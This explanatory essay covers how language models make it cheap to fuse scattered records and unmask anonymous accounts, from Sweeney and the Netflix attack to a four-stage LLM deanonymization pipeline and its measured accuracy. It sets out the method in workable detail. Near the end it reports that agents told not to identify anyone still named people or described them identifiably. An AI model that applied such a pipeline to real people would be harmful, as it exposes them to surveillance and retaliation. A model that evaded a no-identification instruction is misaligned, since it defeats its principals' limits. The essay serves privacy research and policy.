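# How AI lowers the cost of fusing scattered data into population surveillance

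## What is data fusion, and why has its cost protected people?

Data fusion joins records from separate sources into one profile of a person. The records may be public, bought or held by a government, and most reveal little alone. Hanna Orlik, an invented example, is a nurse in a town of eighty thousand. Her hospital's website shows her name, photograph and ward. A running app publishes her morning routes under a username that includes her first name, and the routes begin and end at the same corner. On a local politics forum, an anonymous account complains about the regional government, mentions twelve-hour shifts and once grumbles about finishing a charity race in 58 minutes. Roadside cameras log the number plates of passing cars, including a grey hatchback that stops every second Tuesday near a hall where a strike committee meets.

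The four sources reveal more when they are joined. The photograph in the running app matches the hospital page, so the routes are Orlik's and the corner is close to her home. The race time on the forum matches a run in the app and the shifts fit a ward nurse, which identifies the anonymous critic as Orlik. A vehicle register ties the hatchback to her street. Anyone who has the combined data knows where she lives, when her house is empty, what she thinks of the government and where she spends her Tuesdays. The camera log is the least familiar of these sources, but such logs are no longer rare. According to The Flaw, Flock Safety makes twenty billion vehicle scans a month in the United States and gathers them in a searchable national database.

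Every step in Orlik's case is record linkage, which means deciding whether two records describe the same person. When one of the records carries a pseudonym or has lost its name, the same decision amounts to deanonymization, which means finding the real identity behind the record. The race time is a quasi-identifier, a fact that identifies no one alone but may do so in combination with others. The Tuesdays are an example of the mosaic effect, in which individually harmless facts reveal something sensitive once combined. Orlik was safe for so long because of practical obscurity, the protection that exists when finding and joining available facts takes too much effort.

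Linkage can also identify the wrong person, since two nurses may well run the same race in 58 minutes. Precision is the share of claimed identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of identifiable people whom a method correctly identifies. Raising one tends to lower the other, because an investigator who names only the obvious cases will seldom be wrong but will miss most identifiable people.

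### How few facts it takes

Researchers knew decades before language models that a few ordinary facts are enough to single out most people. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census counts to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode), sex and date of birth. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

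Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars on two diskettes. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and 365 birthdays in each of a hundred years make 365,000 possible combinations, and Cambridge had only 54,805 voters. If the voters were spread evenly across the combinations, about 86% would have one to themselves. The real share is lower because voters are not spread evenly across ages and neighbourhoods. Hospital records that states released for research often left out names but gave ZIP code, sex and date of birth beside diagnoses. Matching the two files on those three facts restores the names to the hospital records.

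Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the estimate with 2000 census data and got 63%. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) still quotes the earlier, higher figure.

A record can also be unique in a table without anyone being able to put a name to it. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a test on volunteers who had given their DNA data to the Personal Genome Project. About 579 of them had supplied their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team searched voter rolls and other public records and put names to 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of those names were right, allowing for nicknames, so the team had correctly named about 40% of the 579.

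Facts other than demographics can also identify people. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-rental company, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed everything except the ratings and their dates. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find their row. Their algorithm scores every row by how well it agrees with the known facts. Obscure films count for more than hits because they narrow the field far more. The algorithm accepts the best row only if its score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations, and otherwise returns no match.

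Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records in the Netflix data, even if two of the eight were entirely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, singled out 68%. Picking one subscriber from 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, equivalent to 19 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. For the people whom two ratings did not single out, only about 3 more bits were needed. Netflix could not have fixed this by deleting the identifying columns, because almost any film could help identify someone.

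In a much smaller demonstration on real people, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, where people rate films publicly, with the Netflix records and found convincing matches for two. They could then guess at one man's politics and religious views from his private ratings. They kept the sample small because the site's terms restricted automated copying, and they warned that it could not show what share of the site's users an attacker could find.

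People's movements are as distinctive as their tastes. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) examined fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with times recorded to the hour and locations to the nearest antenna. Four pairs of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the records coarser did little to protect their anonymity.

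Some researchers replied that the dataset was too small to prove much, and that people would be harder to tell apart in a country-sized one. One such estimate put the share of unique records in a dataset of some 20 million as low as 1%. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*. They measured how uniqueness fell as they enlarged a sample to a million people, where four points still made 98% unique, and built a statistical model to estimate uniqueness in larger populations. The model's estimate for 60 million people is 93%. Their mathematical lower bound is only 22%, though a fifth point raises it to 87%. They also ran the sceptics' method on their own data, using two points. It predicted that 30% of a million people would be unique, but the measured figure was about 70%. This is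 fairly strong evidence against the 1% estimate, but the 93% is still an extrapolation from a dataset one sixtieth the size.

### Four costs

Although so little information is enough, most people stayed obscure, mainly because watching everyone cost too much. Targeted surveillance means watching particular suspects, while population surveillance means keeping profiles on all or most people in a territory. A state will pay a great deal to follow one suspect but cannot pay the same sum sixty million times over, so the cost per person determines which kind of surveillance it can afford. That cost has four parts: collecting the data, joining it, interpreting it and acting on it.

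Collecting data became cheap long before language models. A mobile network has to track roughly where every phone is to deliver calls. Kamp's *Surveillance Too Cheap to Meter* (2021) points out that the uncertainty in that position has shrunk from tens of kilometres in the 1960s to tens of metres, and that storing the records costs next to nothing. To discard them, phone companies would have to change equipment, back-office systems and customer contracts, which would cost more than continuing to keep them.

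Joining data was cheap only when the files shared columns, as the Cambridge voter list and the hospital records did. A computer can match such files in moments. Sweeney's method needs nothing more sophisticated than that, and the Netflix attack needed one good algorithm for one kind of table. But nobody had entered Orlik's "race time" or "shift pattern" in a field, so a person had to read his forum posts, notice the clue and think of checking it against a running app. Lermen and colleagues say pseudonymous accounts survived two decades of alarming research because the attacks needed either structured data or skilled investigators, whom people with money or power reserved for valuable targets. Language models can now do much of that reading and checking. According to the same paper, they mainly use clues that a good investigator would also have spotted, but at a lower cost.

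Interpreting a joined record means working out what it shows, such as whether the Tuesday stops are for choir practice or a strike committee, and whether that matters. Computers could count, sort and flag, and they could censor posts that contained listed words, though people soon learned to avoid those words. Understanding a conversation still required a person to listen to it.

Acting on the result still requires the most human work of the four. A system such as Flock's can send an alert and a route to a patrol car within seconds, but an officer still makes the stop. Trying, imprisoning or firing someone also takes people. Cheaper information does not lower the cost of these actions, but it does let a government choose its targets more carefully.

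### Cost as a safeguard

Lawyers recognized some time ago that the expense of surveillance protected people's privacy. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Harry Surden, a legal scholar, had already called such protections structural rights, because physical and technical obstacles make some conduct so costly that they protect people much as a legal right would. New technology can remove a structural right without a vote by any legislature.

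Alito offered no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) did in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, starting from an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Following a car through a city unnoticed takes about five cars, positioned around the target so that one of them can keep following whichever way it turns.

| Method of following one suspect | Agents' work | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
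|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | Five agents throughout | $184,800 | $275 |
| Radio beeper on the car | Two agents in a car behind | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device on the car | Four agent-hours to fit and remove it | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location from the phone company (cheapest carrier) | None in the field | $30 | $0.04 |

The beeper saves money but still requires two agents on the road. The GPS device requires none, and the price falls by a factor of nearly three hundred. Bankston and Soltani used this drop to propose a rule of thumb that when a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the constitutional limits on searches should apply. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

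An older objection to rules of this kind is that they treat efficient policing as an offence, which the Supreme Court refused to do in a 1983 case about a tracking beeper. "Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" replies that ordinary gains in efficiency are welcome, and that the problem is sudden, very large gains in police power without new legal limits. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but cost was always a crude safeguard. It protected burglars as well as dissidents, and it did not protect a dissident whom the government thought worth spending $184,800 to follow.

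These estimates also leave out the cost of reviewing the location data or using it in an investigation. That cost is small for one suspect, because an analyst can easily read a month of one car's movements. For a million suspects, reviewing the data becomes most of the total cost.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses that remaining expense to distinguish surveillance from spying. His example in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, 2023) is a private detective. A detective hired for surveillance reports where a person went, what they bought and whom they talked to, while one hired to spy plants a bug and reports what was said. Phones, payment cards and apps made it cheap to surveil everybody at once, and because companies keep the records, an investigator can also find out where someone was last year. Spying still required a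 person to listen. Schneier predicted that AI would remove that requirement, so that a government could ask who was planning to attend a protest and get an answer from everyone's conversations. The essay includes no measurements, and Schneier conceded that the tools of the time missed important things, adding that human listeners do too.

### What it took to do it by hand

East Germany came closer than most states to supplying all the labour that population surveillance required. Its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informants in 1989, in a country of 16.4 million, according to *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012). BStU, the German archive that holds the Stasi's files, gives almost the same numbers for 1988. The informant count is an estimate by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, which replaced an earlier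 estimate of 174,000, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). The Stasi had one employee for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Including informants, about one in every 59 inhabitants worked for the Stasi.

All this labour covered many people, but without much depth. The central card file listed six million people, about a million of them West Germans, but Jedlitschka notes that some files run to a few pages and others to more than a hundred volumes. Watching one person closely took many hours of work. In one file that The Beachwood Reporter published, an agent began following a man at 4:15 on a Friday afternoon, saw the lights go out at 9:38, waited outside all night and handed over at seven the next morning to a colleague, who followed the man until ten that evening.

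Watching one person around the clock takes more than four employees working forty hours each, since a week has 168 hours. If all 91,000 Stasi employees had done nothing else, they could have shadowed about 21,700 people, or one East German in 750. For everyone else, the Stasi had to rely on its reputation for being everywhere, which Jedlitschka regards as crucial to the regime's power. Its capacity to tap phones was limited too. In Reason's *Former East German Stasi Officer Stunned by Extent of NSA Snooping*, former lieutenant colonel Wolfgang Schmidt says his department could tap 40 lines at a time and had to drop someone to start on a new person.

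## How does a language model join scattered records about one person?

The Stasi relied on clerks to judge whether two cards in its files described the same person. Statistical offices elsewhere had already begun to use computers for this, with a method that two Canadian government statisticians published in 1969. Much matching software still uses that method.

### Weights for matching fields

In *Theory for Record Linkage*, Fellegi and Sunter compare two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is less than 1 because people move, marry and mistype. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds a weight of log2(m/u) to the pair's score. A field that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is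 normally negative, and a missing field adds nothing. Base 2 is a convention. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues recommend it in *Probabilistic record linkage* (2015) because each extra point then doubles the strength of the evidence.

Suppose an official has Hanna Orlik's payroll record from the hospital, with an old address on it, and wants to find her in a register of the town's 80,000 residents. With invented but plausible probabilities, her payroll record and her entry in the register compare like this:

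| Field | Result | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname (Orlik) | agrees | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.2 |
| Date of birth | agrees | 0.97 | 0.00005 | +14.2 |
| Sex | agrees | 0.99 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Street | disagrees | 0.90 | 0.001 | −3.3 |
| Total | | | | +25.1 |

Converting the total to odds requires subtracting log2(80,000), or 16.3, because only one of the 80,000 entries is hers. That leaves 8.8, or odds of about 450 to 1 that the entry is Orlik's. Most of the evidence comes from her rare surname and her date of birth. If her surname were Smith and one resident in a hundred shared it, the odds would fall below 5 to 1.

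Fellegi and Sunter then set two thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the "possible links" in between to a person for review. They proved that, for any chosen rates of false links and missed links, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided. They wanted few undecided pairs because manual review was expensive. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, a set of seminar slides from the Basque statistics office, shows how much labour manual matching took. In an operation without computer matching, 3,000 clerks worked for six months and the false match rate was 5%. In 1990, with a computer matching 75% of the records, 200 clerks needed six weeks and the rate was 0.2%. If the two jobs were of similar size, the labour fell sixtyfold, decades before language models.

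### Why free text was the barrier

This arithmetic assumes that both files have the same columns and spell their contents the same way. Sayers and colleagues join two files on four people by exact first and last name and get only one match, because of stray capitals, hyphens, nicknames and misspellings. Cleaning the data and scoring partial agreement between spellings both fix some of this, but the scores compare spelling rather than meaning. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gives the example of "Robert", which scores 0.97 out of 1 for similarity with "Roberta" but only 0.50 with "Bob".

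Dasanaike compared standard Fellegi–Sunter software with a method built on pre-trained language models. One test was to find North Carolina voters who had moved house among a million records, using name and birth year, and every method linked nearly all of them. The language models did much better when the records were less uniform. An earlier paper, *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026), matched Californian political candidates to voter records, where a "Tony" on the ballot may be registered as "Anthony". The older software got 23% right and the language models 99%, in a small test where every candidate had a match to find. With longer texts, such as a bill and its summary, the older programs found almost no matches, because they compare spelling, and nearly all pairs of long texts differ in spelling by about the same amount.

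Forum posts are written in paragraphs, so one way to match them to other records is to have a language model put their details into a table and then apply the older scoring method. Lermen and colleagues tried something close to this when they matched profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network, to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. For each forum user, a model filled in a fixed list of 332 possible attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and a scoring rule adapted from the Netflix attack ranked the candidates. The right account ranked first only about one time in twenty, presumably in part because a fixed list has no place for odd details like Orlik's race time.

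### Extract, Search, Reason, Calibrate

Lermen and colleagues instead propose a four-stage method that needs no such list. At its best, it found 68% of the people who could be found, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct.

The Extract stage turns free text into facts. A model reads everything an account has posted, discards what reveals nothing about the author and condenses the rest into a short profile. For Orlik's forum account, it might list a health worker on twelve-hour shifts, a critic of the regional government and a runner with a 58-minute race. An investigator used to do this reading, and a clerk used to enter the results. With a model, nobody has to choose the columns beforehand. In an experiment on film discussions, the model estimated a numerical rating from the tone of a comment when the author had not given one.

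The program uses search to narrow the list of possible matches. A second kind of model, an embedding model, converts each profile into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. "Nights on the ward" ends up near "hospital nurse" although the phrases share no words. The program then keeps the candidates whose vectors are closest to that of the profile it is trying to match, between 15 and 100 of them in the experiments.

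The equivalent step in classical linkage is blocking. Two files of 100,000 records make ten billion pairs, far too many for the computers of 1969 to compare, so programs compared only records that shared some key, such as a region or the sound of a surname. If a woman changed her surname when she married, the program might never compare her new record with her old one. Search does not depend on any single key. Dasanaike's related method, which also starts with vectors, checked 1,000 records against a million without blocking in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Search also misses people. In one experiment by Lermen and colleagues, the right candidate was among the nearest 15 for only about 80% of people, and the later stages could not recover the rest.

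Similar vectors are not enough to identify one person, since a town may have several nurses who run and complain about the government. In the Reason stage, a language model compares the shortlisted profiles with the target and chooses the most likely match, or none. In some of the experiments, a cheap model chose a match and a stronger one checked only that pair, which kept the cost down. Detectives, or clerks reviewing possible links, used to do this work.

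Lermen and colleagues illustrate this stage with invented film reviews. The target gave a film 7 out of 10 and loved one actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate gave it 8 and praised the visuals, another gave it 6 and praised the same actor in the same scene, and a third gave it 3 and thought the actor ruined it. The first two candidates' ratings are equally close to the target's, and the model chooses the candidate who mentions the fight. Fellegi and Sunter's method could use that clue only if somebody had already created a field for it. But anyone can check the weights in a Fellegi–Sunter score, while a model's explanation of its choice may not accurately describe how it chose.

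The Calibrate step assigns a confidence to each proposed match, and the program abstains when the confidence is too low. This replaces the two thresholds of the 1969 method. The Netflix algorithm abstained when the second-best match scored too close to the best, but Lermen and colleagues found that a language model's stated confidence worked better than measuring that gap between vectors. Because the stated confidence isn't calculated from counted frequencies, the only way to learn whether "0.9" means a 90% chance of a correct match is to test it on pairs whose answer is known.

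The researchers also tried ranking proposed matches with a tournament. A model compares two matches at a time and judges which is more plausible. After fifteen rounds against opponents of similar standing, as in a chess tournament, the program ranks all the matches. This worked well on Reddit accounts whose history the researchers had split in two. On film reviews, where a stronger model had already checked each match, it did worse than the plain confidence number. A tournament needs a large set of proposed matches to compare, so it suits an organization looking for thousands of people but is no use to somebody looking for one.

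Abstaining matters because many of the people in a search are not in the other file. Dasanaike's results suggest that the older Fellegi–Sunter method is still competitive here when the data is tidy. Fellegi–Sunter programs did better than the language models when the true record was missing for one North Carolina voter in five and no method had labelled examples for setting its cutoff.

### Traits that nobody stated

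The Extract stage can also infer facts that the writer never stated. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the public Reddit comments of individual users and had them guess traits such as location, income and sex. The guesses were often correct. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known example from this line of work. A blogger complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", mentions the price of "34d" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are closely associated with Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and the series first aired in 1990. Together, these details suggest a woman aged 45 to 50 in Melbourne. Her age is the least certain part, since she may have seen a repeat.

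Inferred traits are less certain than stated ones, but they keep most of their value for matching records under Fellegi and Sunter's scoring method. If one person in ten has a trait and the record of it is certain, agreement on that trait adds 3.3 points to the match score. If the record is a guess that is right two times in three, m, the probability that two records of the same person agree, drops to about 0.67, and agreement still adds 2.7 points.

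A list of names can reveal people's likely race or religion. Dasanaike gave models the names and counties of Florida voters and had them label each voter as white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or other. The best model in that test, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched the voter's own declaration 83.8% of the time, against 78.0% for the established statistical method. The models don't need the census tables of surnames that the statistical method uses, so they can also be applied in countries without such tables. In Lebanon, where the voter file records religious sect, the same model chose correctly among seven sects for 66.5% of voters. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects.

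Such errors can be large. With extended reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a sample as white when only a quarter was. Still, a large model isn't needed to classify every name. Dasanaike used about 1,200 names labelled by Gemini to train a very small model, which then classified 75.7% of American voters correctly and runs on a local machine at no further charge per name.

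If the model accepts images, the Extract stage can also take facts from photographs, such as a shop sign, a uniform or a race number. Matching faces, as in the link between Orlik's hospital page and her running app, is a different task, which face-recognition software does by comparing measurements of the faces. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the image contains no face. A student posts a screenshot of an email accepting a "first paper" at a security conference, with the name masked. Another post by the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. That city has only one university, and the conference publishes its accepted papers with their authors and affiliations. Combining the two posts with the list of papers reveals the student's name, which appears in neither post. This method would fail in a city with several universities.

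The four-stage experiments used only text, so they do not measure how much photographs would add. One comparison in Dasanaike's paper suggests that they do not always help much. For a set of American elected officials, Gemini inferred race from name and place with 90.4% accuracy, while a model built for the task that used names and photographs of their faces reached 88.8%.

### How many facts are enough?

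Bits roughly measure how much a fact narrows the search for a person. A fact that is true of a share p of the population carries −log2(p) bits, so a fact true of half the population carries one bit. This is Fellegi and Sunter's weight with m set to 1 and u set to p. The digital-rights group EFF calculated that singling out one person from the world's 6.625 billion people in 2007 took 32.6 bits. Living in the American ZIP code 40203, which had 452 residents, supplied 23.8 of them. A birthday without the year added 8.5, leaving perhaps a couple of people, and sex added one more bit.

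Daniel Prewitt, another invented person, lives in a country of 340 million. Singling him out takes log2(340 million), or about 28.3 bits of information. He runs an anonymous account, and its posts reveal his town (which holds 1 in 5,000 of the population), his job as a librarian (1 in 2,000) and his hobby, amateur radio (1 in 500). These facts provide 12.3, 11.0 and 9.0 bits, or about 32 bits in total. Multiplying the three fractions gives one person in five billion, so we would expect about 0.07 other people in the country to match. If an investigator finds that Prewitt fits all three facts, the odds that the account is his are about 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

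That figure depends on the three facts being independent, and real facts about people seldom are. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Those Prying Eyes* explains that Narayanan named his blog "33 Bits of Entropy" because identifying a person takes 33 independent bits. Cook notes in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that even sex and age are linked, because more boys are born and women live longer. Sayers and colleagues note that records that agree on postcode are likely to agree on street and county too.

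In Prewitt's case the error could be serious. His town has 68,000 people, so at the national rate it would have 34 librarians, and dividing 34 by 500 gives the 0.07. But suppose the town has a large university and employs 170 librarians, and that librarians are five times as likely as other people to be radio amateurs. The expected number of other matches is then 170 divided by 100, or 1.7. The three facts provide 27.6 bits instead of 32.2, and the chance that Prewitt is the author falls from 94% to about 37%. Dependence can also have the opposite effect, since two facts that rarely occur together fit fewer people than the multiplication suggests.

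Fellegi and Sunter knew that their method assumed independence between groups of fields, but they believed that with enough identifying information it was "quite robust against departures from independence". That defence is reasonable when the aim is to rank pairs of records, because the right pair will usually still rank first, but it is weaker when somebody will act on the stated probability. More text also helps, because one more independent fact, true of 1 person in 50, would cut Prewitt's rivals from 1.7 to 0.03.

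The calculation also assumes that every extracted fact is true. If a model inferred the town, the job and the hobby, and each inference had an independent 80% chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time. Otherwise, the description would not fit Prewitt, and the search might find someone else who does fit it.

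## How often can AI name the person behind an anonymous account or text?

Published success rates range from under 3% to over 60%, and much of that range comes from who the subjects were and how much they had put online. The rate is also hard to measure because researchers can score a guess only if they already know the answer, and people whose identity they know were rarely hiding it. Lermen and colleagues, who published their experiments with the four-stage method in February 2026, worked around this in two ways. They either removed the identifying details from accounts whose owners had publicly linked them to their real names, or split one account's history in two and tested whether the method could match the halves.

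### Accounts whose owners had given their names

In the hardest test, an agent had to identify people from descriptions alone by searching the open web. The test used 338 Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn page in their public biography. A model condensed each user's posts into a profile and deleted the user's name, username, personal websites and code repositories. It kept universities, places, hobbies and the names of colleagues, because a search for a colleague's name finds only the colleague. For each profile, the agent either named someone or abstained.

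In a test by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest, for a recall of 67% at a precision of 90%. It cost between $1 and $4 per person. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they did not test any investigators. The agent identified a smaller share of people in two smaller tests on Reddit. Among 25 academics whose usernames had revealed their real names, it named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn page on a forum about software careers, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Many of those 36 wrote about software jobs in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project.

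All of these people had tied the account to their name, so they had probably written more openly than someone with a reason to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They argue that this inflates the share of people correctly identified but not the rate of wrong guesses, since a cautious attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an ordinary account. Their own results are too uneven to settle the point, as the agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the academics and 3% of the people on the careers forum.

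Precision could also fall even if the rate of wrong guesses stayed the same. Suppose the agent correctly identified the people behind only 10 of 100 ordinary accounts and still named the wrong person for 7 others. Then 10 of its 17 names, or 59%, would be right. An agent that abstained more often on thin profiles would do better, as this one did on the careers forum.

*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent linked anonymous accounts to the volunteers who owned them. Volunteers can check whether a match is correct.

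### Matching one list of people to another

The web agent relied on search engines that its users cannot inspect, and it gave one answer per person, with no way to trade recall for precision. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran the four-stage method on three closed sets of accounts. In the first, the attacker knows who someone is and wants to find their pseudonymous account. The method had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The other two sets, described below the table, came from Reddit.

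| Task | People to find | Candidates | Netflix-style algorithm, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Film posts in one set of forums to film posts in another | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Earlier to later half of a Reddit history | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

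Most of the gain in the LinkedIn test came from having a model read the shortlisted profiles. Searching by similarity alone found 4.4% of the people at 99% precision. Adding a reasoning model raised that to 36.0% with low reasoning effort and 45.1% with high.

The film test was much harder because the method had so little data. Lermen and colleagues took people who had posted both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and reduced their posts to film titles, estimated ratings and dates. Nearly half of these people had mentioned only one film in both places. At 99% precision, the method found about 270 of the 9,781 people, including 17% of those who had mentioned ten or more films in both places and 1.2% of those who had mentioned one. The researchers left out everyone who had no film in common between the two places, so the rate for all film fans would be lower.

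In the third test, the method did nearly as well at 99% precision as it had on LinkedIn, and better at 90%. The researchers discarded a year of comments between the two halves of each history so that the halves would not cover the same news. Everyone in the test had written at least 200 comments over three years or more. The design avoids the bias towards people who publicize their names. Its weakness is that someone writing under a single username has no reason to change subject or manner halfway through, while someone with a separate anonymous account may keep their town, job and hobbies out of it.

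Everyone counted in the table also had a true match among the candidates, which a real attacker could not assume. Lermen and colleagues reran the split-history test with a simpler version of the method and 5,000 extra people who had no match. Recall fell but stayed above zero.

Nobody outside the team can repeat these experiments exactly, because the researchers withheld the agent, code and processed data to prevent misuse. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability on the Netflix ratings. They asked agents to find one subscriber among 1,000 from a few of that person's ratings. They blurred the dates by up to three weeks and shifted about half of the ratings by a star. The agents could write and run code but could not search the web, and their instructions contained no matching formula.

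With eight known ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 99.0% of the subscribers and the 2008 algorithm found up to 98.8%. With two ratings, GPT-5 found 79.2% and the algorithm found 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on how much error in the dates it tolerated. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, with large variation between repeats, because it often left several candidates unresolved. The old algorithm is still a strong competitor on structured records, so a gap as wide as 45.1% to 0.1% is unlikely there.

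### Released data with no answer key

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts of an AI interviewing people, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. Because these were real people who had not linked the transcripts to their names, trying to identify them is closer to real use than a test on edited accounts, but nobody outside the company could look up whether a name was right.

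In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had a model pick out the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work. An agent with web search then looked for publications that fitted each interview and rated its confidence in each candidate on a five-level scale. Li repeated the search until it produced no new candidates at the highest level. Seven interviews had a candidate at that level. Li read each of these transcripts beside the publication and accepted six matches, because the methods, results, timing and team all agreed. The seventh scientist's paper was apparently still under review. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

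If the publication is a thesis, finding it identifies the interviewee, because a thesis has one author. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Even a short list could do harm, because some interviewees had criticized colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills.

Li notified Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested that it withdraw the data and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publishing their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description and had taken no further action as of 8 January 2026.

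Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 scientists from the same set who had talked about past research. It named 11, but the researchers noticed that two of the transcripts contradicted the academic's profile, which left nine. They believe they found 50% more scientists than Li, but they say nobody can fully verify either number. A match that looks plausible to a person is weak evidence, because an agent that searches the whole web for someone who fits will usually find someone who fits quite well. Even if every match is right, Li identified 5% of the 125 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues identified 7%.

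AI can still identify some people from the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of usernames. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for themselves and picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests. For ten of them, a web-searching agent found a name that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose distinctive histories, this rate can't be used to estimate how many AOL users an agent could identify.

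### Interviews with known answers

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, built a test in which the person behind each text is known. They chose 822 people from a Reddit forum where users announce who they are and invite questions. Each had linked to at least one working web page about themselves. A language model extracted facts about each person from those pages. Another model then wrote an invented interview in which the person talks about using AI at work and mentions some of the facts in passing. Reviewers redacted people's names, along with titles or companies that would give the speaker away. Thirty people each read ten interviews, half of them real, and could not tell the real from the invented; 49.3% of their judgments were correct.

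Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each combining a model, a reasoning setting, and web search on or off. An agent could make up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers removed all search results from the original Reddit forum. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Users can download these models and run them without the developers' supervision, so safeguards that a company applies on its own servers would not stop those users.

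These accuracy figures count an answer as right if any of the names an agent listed was right, and agents often listed several. Of all the names listed by the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% were correct. Of the names that agents marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking any by hand, though they would lose some right ones too. The published scoring rule also allows for spelling differences, so loosely that "Michael Stone" would count as a match for "Michael Brown", though wrong guesses that share the right first name are presumably rare.

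Masking names did little to protect people. Wen and Li used 143 interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, so accuracy averaged over 12 configurations started high, at 75.1%. After standard software blanked out the names of people, places and organizations, average accuracy fell only to 62.0%, and 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one configuration. Most of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases. In an interview with Hanna Orlik, the software would remove the name of her hospital but leave the twelve-hour shifts, the charity race and the strike committee.

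Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing average accuracy to 34.2%, but it put falsehoods into the record. Some agents detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. Wen and Li also trained a small model to find and delete the most revealing phrases, which reduced accuracy about as much, to 35.1%, while changing 2.6% of the text.

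Telling the model before the task not to identify anyone lowered accuracy more than any other defence, from 75.1% to 21.6%. But the agents still named somebody in 727 of 1,716 attempts, and about half of those names were wrong. In 37% of the attempts where an agent gave no name, the right name had already appeared in its search results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under this instruction, but it had retrieved the right one for 62% of the people. Agents that withheld the name often still described the person. One listed a research fellowship in biochemical engineering, two universities and an unusual lectureship, which would be enough for a reader to find the person with one search.

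### Search or memory?

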